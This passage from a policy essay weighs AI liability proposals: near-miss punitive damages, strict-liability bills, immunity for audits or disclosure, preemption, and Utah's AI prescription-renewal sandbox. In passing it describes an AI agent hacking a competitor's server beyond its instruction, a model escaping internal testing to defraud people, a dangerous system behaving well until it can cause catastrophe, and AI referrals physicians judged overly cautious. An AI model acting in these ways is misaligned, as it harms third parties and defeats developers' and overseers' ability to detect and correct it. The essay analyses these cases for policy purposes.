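He would also require insurance, with the amount rising as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. This partly answers the argument in the 2026 version of Guerreiro and colleagues' paper. From the day of deployment, an optimistic developer would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the danger. But insurers may not want the business. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies. If no insurer will sell cover, only developers rich enough to insure themselves can deploy, which would leave the market to the largest companies, as Andreessen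 Horowitz fears broad liability will.

American courts would have to change their rules on punitive damages to adopt the plan. They normally reserve these damages for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the actual loss. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He replies that state courts have the power to change these rules and that legislatures could do so sooner. His original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would also shrink the plaintiffs' windfall.

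A jury would also have to quantify a disaster that never occurred. Weil concedes that this is very hard, but points out that a regulator deciding how strict to be needs the same estimate before anything has gone wrong. The jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it is less reassuring to developers, because a regulator's mistaken estimate might delay a product while a jury's could cost billions of dollars.

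A deeper weakness of the plan is that it depends on small failures to give warning of large ones. If a dangerous system is likely to behave well until it can do enormous damage, developers can expect never to pay. Worse, they might learn to prevent the small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledged that danger. He wants the formula for damages to give heavy weight to how closely the risk of small failures tracks the risk of catastrophe, so that developers gain most from precautions that reduce both. A court would then have to estimate that relationship as well, which nobody knows how to do.

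Economic theory supports part of Weil's plan. In a model of AI-powered products, Chen et al. find that charging developers more than the harm caused by ordinary accidents can stop them from giving their systems too much autonomy. But when developers can direct research at extreme risks, no liability rule produces the best result, and rules that limit those risks can do better. Weil also wants regulation and public money for what damages cannot achieve, including safety research, which any company can copy once someone has paid for it. His disagreement with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whom he was answering, is about whether liability or regulation should come first. They would use lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

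Weil also expects some developers to leave a country with strong liability if the rules really constrain them. They would still owe damages to people they injured there, but victims would struggle to collect from a company with few assets in the country. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that they are feasible.

### Who wants developers to pay

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), published in July, is a model state law that would impose strict liability for catastrophes, treating frontier AI as the law treats blasting or storing explosives. A developer would owe damages, however careful it had been, if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or destroyed $1 billion of property, in one event or over twelve months.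 The Illinois bill would grant immunity for nearly the same events. Anthropic opposed that bill, even though it is one of the developers the bill could protect.

The draft covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of catastrophic harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for catastrophes it could reasonably have foreseen, including those caused by modified copies. Contracts that make a customer reimburse the developer would be void. Since strict liability begins only with a catastrophe, it applies when the developer is least likely to be able to pay, whereas Weil's near-miss damages would apply earlier.

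The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller harms. Victims would still have to show a defect, but developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. The bill would apply whenever a resident of the state is hurt or people can use the model there, so a developer could not escape it by moving its headquarters to a state with a liability shield.

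Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft covers harm done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

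The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December, contains a similar idea. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would make developers liable to third parties for actions by their models that nobody intended. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies and create a power to block dangerous models. This is closer to Guerreiro and colleagues' first proposal than to Weil's because it relies on inspection before release as well as damages afterwards.

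A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, depends more on fault. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as imposing criminal and civil liability on the developers and operators of agents that hack. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Hawley planned to hold developers responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. This divides liability according to who could have prevented the harm, but a victim would have to prove recklessness, which is harder than proving negligence.

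The Trump administration also favours liability over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argues that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

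This position is in tension with the White House's own March framework, which recommended that Congress bar states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The two are compatible if developers are responsible for what their systems do unprompted and users for what they tell the systems to do, but that distinction is hard to make when an agent chooses its own methods.

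### When an agent acts on its own

Suppose a retailer asks an AI agent to find out what a competitor charges, and the agent breaks into the competitor's server. When the competitor sues, the retailer points out that it gave an ordinary instruction, and the developer shows that it tested the agent carefully and did not choose the task. If a court finds that both took reasonable care, the competitor bears the loss under negligence law. Criminal law may not help either, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, and neither company intended a break-in. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

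Few court decisions say who pays in such a case or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. In terms of Shavell's model, nobody can tell developers what *s* is. This uncertainty matters for Bessent and Sacks's position because a company that expects to win most of these cases will take few precautions, and existing law will not replace the rules that the administration declines to write.

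Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more hopeful at a Senate hearing on September 30. He said judges have adapted old principles to new machines for centuries, and that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both apply to AI. Yet he too urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Weil wants a statute because it would act faster. He argues that companies change their behaviour in response to the damages they expect to pay, and a legislature can announce those before the first accident.

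Strict liability would give the retailer's competitor someone to sue, and the Future of Life Institute's drafts expressly reject the defence that a model acted on its own. But it would not settle how much of the loss the retailer should bear. If the developer always pays, its customers have less reason to watch their agents or limit the passwords they hand over, which is a moral hazard. The institute's catastrophe bill exempts customers from its strict liability but not from negligence claims. Its product bill lets a victim collect the whole loss from any developer, distributor or customer whose conduct was a direct enough cause, and leaves the companies to divide it afterwards.

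Without a statute, judges will have to work out that division one lawsuit at a time. Immunity for developers would end many of those lawsuits before a court could decide what care an agent's developer owes.

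## The case for immunity in exchange for disclosure or audits

Conditional immunity shields a developer from liability if it discloses its safety tests or passes an audit. It is an attempt to settle what care the developer owes before anyone is harmed. The trade makes the public safer only if the disclosure or audit prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

### Documents for doctors and lawyers

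The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a bill introduced by U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would shield developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In exchange, a developer must publish a model card and the model specification before deployment. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden prompt it receives before each conversation and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer must also tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses. It may withhold trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each omission in writing.

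A developer loses the immunity if it acts recklessly or commits wilful misconduct, and clients can still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. Suppose a company learns on March 1 that its radiology tool overlooks one kind of tumour, and it updates its documents on March 31. A patient whose tumour the tool missed on March 15 cannot sue the company unless she can prove recklessness or wilful misconduct. If the company misses the deadline, it loses protection only for later harm that results from the missing update. The bill does not require the company to repair the tool, although leaving a known and dangerous fault in place might count as reckless.

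Nobody inspects the documents until after an injury, when a court would compare the model card with industry standards and with what other developers publish. If the whole industry tests poorly, a developer that honestly describes its own poor testing still qualifies for immunity.

The bill relies on professionals to use the disclosures to make care safer. A doctor who can still be sued for malpractice has good reason to read the documents and avoid a bad tool. But she can't fix the tool, and she may be unable to spot its mistakes when she sees one patient at a time. The bill's main definition of "error" covers output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Foreseeable harm is the usual subject of a negligence suit, so the immunity removes the claims a patient would be most likely to win against the developer.

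### A certificate from a licensed inspector

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed that a government commission license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. If the developer passed, it would be certified and immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

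A certified developer would remain liable for its own actions. If its model escaped from an internal test and defrauded strangers, for example, they could sue the developer. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. The developer would lose its immunity if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and its inspector could withdraw the certificate if the developer broke the standards.

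Developers may choose the most lenient inspector. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke an inspector's licence, which would remove the immunity of every developer that the inspector has certified. A company then has reason to avoid a lax inspector, because it could lose its own protection if another client caused a disaster. The threat is less convincing if most of the industry uses the same inspector, since the commission would have to expose all of those companies to lawsuits at once. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument. He also expects inspectors to recruit staff from the companies they inspect, and suggests making these recruits sell their shares and limiting their number.

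Ball limits the immunity to misuse because he sees AI as a platform, like the telephone network or the electricity grid. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Yet he says only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility for tasks such as making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and monitoring for illicit requests. Immunity for misuse weakens a developer's reason to do that work, so the inspector has to require it. Ball acknowledges that many platform industries with this protection are also among the most heavily regulated.

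California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, had a similar design. Under the original bill, certification by a private body would have given developers an affirmative defense in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The bill did not pass that year, and California instead enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Other states have approached private verification cautiously. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a Virginia law only tells officials to study whether private verification is feasible and what effects it would have. Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill for a voluntary pilot.

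### Immunity for catastrophes in Illinois

Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the full shield to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, and offer weaker protection or none above that. SB 3444, Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham's Illinois bill on "critical harms", would have done the reverse. The bill defines these harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

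Under the threshold, a developer could have owed less if its agent killed more people. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, a developer whose agent killed 99 people could owe $495 million, while one whose agent killed 100 could owe nothing.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results at release, though the bill's official synopsis mentions only publication. But the developer would have written the protocol itself. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and monitoring, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. The protocol also had to state "whether and how" the developer would use outside testers, so the developer could have said it would not. Because the duty to follow the protocol covered the period before release,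 a company that later abandoned its promised monitoring might have kept its immunity.

There were easier ways to qualify. A developer needed neither document if it foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by accepting the European Union's requirements, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency study its models, even if the agency found them dangerous. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counted. California and New York already had frontier AI laws, so a developer could arguably have gained immunity in Illinois by following laws it already had to obey.

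The developer would have lost protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, so a company that carelessly failed to notice the risk would have been immune. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that fault is usually legally irrelevant when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. The bill had no audit provision. It prohibited false statements to the attorney general about a federal agreement, but set no penalty for them.

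### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI supported the bill in April. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, testified for it and warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, also quotes a company spokesperson who supported "approaches like this" for reducing the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

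Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told Munis that the bill offered a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Cunningham soon said that sweeping relief was "highly unlikely" to survive in the final version. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that backed a rival bill, reported that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But the question, as the group described it, did not mention what the companies would do in return.

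Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony to the Illinois Senate in May: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The bill required developers to publish a protocol only if they wanted immunity, so without the safe harbor it would have contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support. Cunningham had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

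OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously in late May. Several technology trade groups opposed it, including one backed by Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. According to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, the law mainly requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, undergo an independent audit every year and publish the results. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

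JURIST lists no protection from lawsuits among the law's provisions. By that account, Illinois got more than SB 3444 would have required, including an outside audit, without limiting its residents' right to sue. The federal government is also seeking audits without offering immunity. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

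A defender of conditional immunity can reply that these audits place little burden on the companies. Illinois auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety policies, and Transformer took OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements as a sign that neither expects compliance to be onerous. Companies might resist a more demanding standard unless they got something in return. But a legislature that can require audits can also require that standard, so it needs to offer immunity only if it lacks the votes to impose it.

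The fines alone are too small to replace lawsuits. A $3 million fine is 0.3 percent of the $1 billion in property damage that SB 3444 treated as a critical harm. Defenders of immunity for catastrophes can correctly reply that a company couldn't pay the damages from a trillion-dollar disaster anyway. But SB 3444 would also have removed liability for disasters costing a few billion dollars. Investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May, and a company of that size might well be able to pay for such a disaster.

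### Publishing a protocol or meeting a standard

The earlier example of a faulty AI system shows how much the condition for immunity matters. In that example, two precautions costing $80,000 in total cut the expected harm from $200,000 to $50,000. Suppose that publishing a protocol costs $5,000, and that an audit to confirm the company took both precautions costs $10,000.

| Rule | Precautions the company takes | Company's total cost | Expected harm |
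|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no shield | Both | $130,000, of which $50,000 is damages | $50,000 |
| Immunity for publishing a protocol | Neither | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Immunity for passing the audit | Both | $90,000 | $50,000 |

The audit replaces the incentive that immunity removes, because the company has to take both precautions to qualify. The company then saves $40,000 compared with full liability, and the product is just as safe, although the victims now bear the remaining $50,000. Publishing a protocol does not replace that incentive, and requiring the company to follow the protocol doesn't help if the company can promise as little as it likes.

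When certification is voluntary, as in Ball's plan, the company also needs a reason to join. If it expected to pay for only 40 percent of the harm it caused, it could skip both precautions and face $80,000 in expected damages, less than the $90,000 cost of certification. It would join only if it expected to pay for more than 45 percent of the harm. Voluntary certification therefore works best where plaintiffs can already win. Ball similarly expects that some developers would not join in return for a weaker shield.

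Disclosure can improve safety in other ways. Customers may avoid a product with poor test results, and Ball expects developers to value their reputations when they sell to large companies. But customers have much less reason to care about risks to strangers, such as someone else using the model to make a weapon. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and independent auditors to check compliance.

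One federal draft combines audits with immunity, but it protects the auditors rather than the developers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes licensed private auditors who would assess whether a large developer follows its own framework and whether that framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. People who suffer losses from an audited model could not sue its auditor. Since the developer would hire the auditor, the main check on a lenient auditor would be the threat of losing its licence.

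Even a real standard gives a developer little reason to invent better precautions, a weakness Weil also sees in negligence law. An immune developer can wait until its inspector requires them. Ball hopes that competition between inspectors will produce better methods, but developers choose their inspectors and may prefer a cheaper audit to a more thorough one.

### Clear duties and unpredictable juries

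Ball's main reply to critics is that the alternative is worse. Without legislation, judges and juries with no particular expertise will probably write the first serious standards for frontier AI, and they will answer only the questions raised by the cases that reach them. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so developers may learn little from years of litigation about what they should do. When juries do decide, they sometimes award very different sums for similar injuries. Ball worries that a single bad ruling could delay American AI development by more than a month during intense competition with China.

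He also expects plaintiffs to sue the richest company rather than the most culpable one. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and the agent injured someone, he argues, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm. The RISE Act's findings include a similar concern, that uncertainty is slowing the adoption of AI in the professions.

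These are good reasons to tell developers in advance what they must do, but they do not establish that a developer who complies should be immune. Ball offers a milder version in which certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. This gives developers much of the guidance Ball wants and still allows lawsuits when an inspector has missed something.

Even with immunity, juries could still decide the worst cases, because the RISE Act, Ball's plan and SB 3444 all exclude reckless developers from protection. After an accident that killed hundreds of people, their families would search the company's internal messages for signs that it had known of the danger, and a jury might have to decide whether it was reckless. Ball's plan would at least give the company an inspector's judgment to rely on before release, while SB 3444 would have given it only its own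 protocol.

### Preemption with nothing in return

Congress could also shield developers by preempting state law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March list of recommendations to Congress, proposes that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Developers would not have to disclose anything or pass an audit to get this protection.

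The extent of the protection depends on what "penalize" covers. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning. If "penalize" covers only fines and other public penalties, the state could not fine the developer, but the victims could still sue it for negligence. If the word also covers damages, the victims could not sue for those either. The framework supports the narrower reading by recommending that Congress preserve states' power to enforce "laws of general applicability" against developers, since negligence law applies to everyone.

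Lawyers and journalists have read the preemption clause differently. The law firm Alston & Bird found its intended reach unclear. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* calls the clause "something like a liability shield", but notes that the wording concerns penalties under state law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would protect developers from lawsuits.

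A ban on state "regulation" can raise similar doubts. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website warned that earlier preemption language would leave victims with "no recourse" against developers, even after a death. It noted that the Supreme Court has counted common law and product liability claims as forms of regulation. A preemption bill can therefore end private lawsuits without mentioning immunity.

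Congress has not adopted the White House's recommendation. In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also let the government block unsafe models and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether injured people would keep their state claims. By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which would preempt stronger state laws.

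Obernolte's draft, which he released in June with Representative Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It expressly preserves common law remedies, general laws and state rules on how people use AI. The preemption would expire after three years. Until then, people could still sue a developer for negligence, including over another person's misuse of its model.

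## The case for waiving rules while keeping lawsuits

A government can also help companies deploy AI without limiting anyone's right to sue. A regulatory sandbox can waive the rule that blocks a test and leave injured people whatever remedies they already had. Supporters argue that a licensing law can forbid a useful product merely because legislators wrote the law before anyone imagined the product. Negligence law avoids this problem because it forbids nothing in advance.

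Utah has applied this approach to medicine. Its best-known participant is Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. Utah lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so the service would have been illegal without a waiver, however well it worked. Zachary Boyd, who directs the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the state wanted innovators to proceed "without waiting years and years for the government to figure itself out".

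Utah does this through regulatory mitigation agreements, which the *Utah Code* defines as contracts that let a company use AI despite a law that might impede it. The terms can include lower fines or time to correct a violation. The National Law Review lists two earlier agreements, one for a teenage mental health app that schools can offer and one for a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions.

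### What Utah waived for Doctronic

A patient who wants a renewal confirms her identity, photographs her pill bottle or old prescription label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The system checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. If her answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, for a $4 fee. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

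Schedule A of *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) lists the waivers. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline doctors for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, if they had no direct contact with the patient. The agreement also waives some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. That record could have helped a patient who later sued, although Doctronic separately promised to log every decision the system makes.

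The waivers bind only the licensing division. The agreement "does not waive or modify any legal remedies available to any individual harmed", and a separate clause preserves the remedies of users, third parties and the rest of the state government. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the two state agencies that arise from its work.

Each month, Doctronic must report how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any patient harm it learns of. Either the company or the state's AI office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and the company loses its protection as soon as either gives notice.

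The contract sets out three phases of review. A Utah-licensed physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision after it is made. From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would keep physicians involved for much longer.

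The agreement suggests that a company will sometimes come to a state for regulatory relief alone. Doctronic already had doctors in all 50 states but needed a state that would let its AI renew prescriptions. It chose Utah, which offered no protection from lawsuits. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said one reason was the state's "most mature AI sandbox", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But one company is weak evidence, and Doctronic had tried to protect itself from lawsuits by other means.

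### The shield in the terms of service

The state had preserved patients' remedies, but Doctronic disclaimed them in its terms of service. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also limited damages to $200 or six months of the patient's fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would exceed $200 only if a patient bought more than 50 renewals in six months.

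Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, about four months after the service opened. It proposed deleting the malpractice waiver, and said the damages limit and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship should not apply when the AI renews prescriptions. American courts often refuse to enforce malpractice waivers, but a patient who reads one may never consult a lawyer. A regulator that wants to preserve lawsuits in a sandbox therefore has to control the company's contracts with its users as well as its own contract with the company. Utah's *Regulatory Relief Process* now lists the customer agreement and the insurance policy among the documents an applicant provides.

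It is also unclear how much the preserved remedies would help injured patients. The doctor who signs a prescription is ordinarily responsible for mistakes in it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether a company behind an AI prescriber has the same responsibility, mostly because no one has brought them the question. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, so a successful plaintiff is more likely to collect. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill that also includes a sandbox, would require such insurance.

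On November 24, Utah's AI office posted a draft bill for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid any mitigation agreement from waiving malpractice liability. If an AI system acts before a clinician reviews its decision, a patient could sue anyone who controls the system, including the developer, as though they were a health care provider. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them.

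The same draft would give clinicians limited protection. A court would presume that a clinician who relied on a mistaken AI output met the standard of care, provided that nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could rebut the presumption, and it would not protect the hospital or the developer. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would do nearly the opposite by shielding the developer and leaving the doctor open to suits. Under Utah's approach, patients can still seek damages from the company that can correct the fault for every patient.

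### What the first five months showed

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician, for reasons such as complications or overdue laboratory tests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. Physicians considered 31 percent of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

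For every 1,000 cases, the AI and the first physician both approved about 655 renewals, and the physician questioned about 65 others that the AI would have approved. Physicians thought another 87 patients could have had their renewal without being referred. The 65 questioned renewals matter more than the 87 referrals, because an unsafe renewal could put a patient in hospital, while an unnecessary referral takes some of her time. The state's AI office welcomed the AI's caution and wrote that it was in no hurry to reduce it.

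Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and they judged each one on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the reviewer might not have known about it either. The state acknowledged in its May memo that a pharmacy database shows which prescriptions a patient picked up but not her recent test results or diagnoses.

The company has cited a higher figure, 97 percent agreement. Fierce Healthcare explains that this counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have sent the second physician some cases the first had approved.

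The sample was small. Journalists obtained state data showing 2,317 requests from January through September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), so the five-month results are based on fewer requests. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317, or about a quarter.

The contract also set no minimum for agreement with physicians, though it listed that agreement as a benchmark. Utah was stricter in its next prescription contract, with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. Legion needs more than 98 percent agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If the state measured agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic's 97 percent would have missed the first threshold.

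After about three months of the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The main hoped-for benefit is that more people will keep taking their medicine. The state's memo cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

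### The licensing board asks for a halt

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on April 20, 2026, calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They learned of the agreement only after it took effect. They argued that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgment, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect or a new drug interaction.

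The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a good answer to the claim that patients were already in danger, but it did not address the board's broader objection, because the pilot is meant to reach a stage where physicians no longer approve each renewal.

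The critics won some changes. The May memo, responding to members of the medical and pharmacy boards, proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of eligible medicines. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The memo also defends the original list as having excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, though the state had evidently included some that its own experts later thought needed it.

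The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined. It did not require access to a patient's full record. Such a requirement would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, who may have the most to gain.

Since then, the AI office has started an independent review of the pilot and formed a working group with the board. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose fully automated renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. In July, doctors were still reviewing every refill, although the company expected full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has also expanded the programme. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*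 (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that the new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Nonalgorithmic reported that the Doctronic pilot was still running on December 1, more than 12 months after the contract was signed. The contract allows one extension of up to a year.

Utah can waive only its own law. The federal Food and Drug Administration oversees AI that directly affects medical care but has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

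### Sandboxes in Europe, Texas and Congress

The EU's sandboxes offer less relief than Utah's. A participant acting in good faith is spared the AI Act's administrative fines but must still follow its rules and remains liable for damage. The protection extends to fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for those laws actively supervised the test and gave guidance on compliance. Participants also receive a report on the test, which can speed up the later safety assessment under the Act.

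Texas goes further in lifting rules. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without a licence or other authorisation that state law would normally require. The attorney general and state agencies cannot punish a participant for breaking a waived law, but the Act's own prohibitions still apply, and participants must report every quarter. Unlike Utah's contract, the sandbox provisions do not expressly preserve injured people's lawsuits. Ordinary negligence claims should survive, because the sandbox protects participants only from state enforcement, but a company could contest claims that depend on the waived law itself.

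In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would create a federal version. Companies would apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers of federal agencies' rules. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Since tort law is mostly state law, waiving a federal rule would leave most injury claims unaffected. But a ten-year waiver would work more like a repeal than a test for the companies that hold it, while their competitors would still have to follow the rule.

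| Sandbox | What a participant escapes | Injured people's lawsuits | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Licensing enforcement over AI renewals | Expressly preserved | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 12 |
| EU AI Act | Administrative fines | Expressly preserved | Set for each test |
| Texas | Licensing requirements and penalties under waived state laws | Not expressly addressed | 36 months, with possible extensions |
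| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Waived rules of federal agencies | Mostly outside the waiver | Two years, renewable up to ten |

### What European developers will still owe

The liability that Europe's sandboxes preserve is about to grow. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the developer strictly liable for defects. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It leaves purely financial losses and discrimination to other laws.

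An injured person must prove the defect and its link to the damage, as in American product liability. But courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

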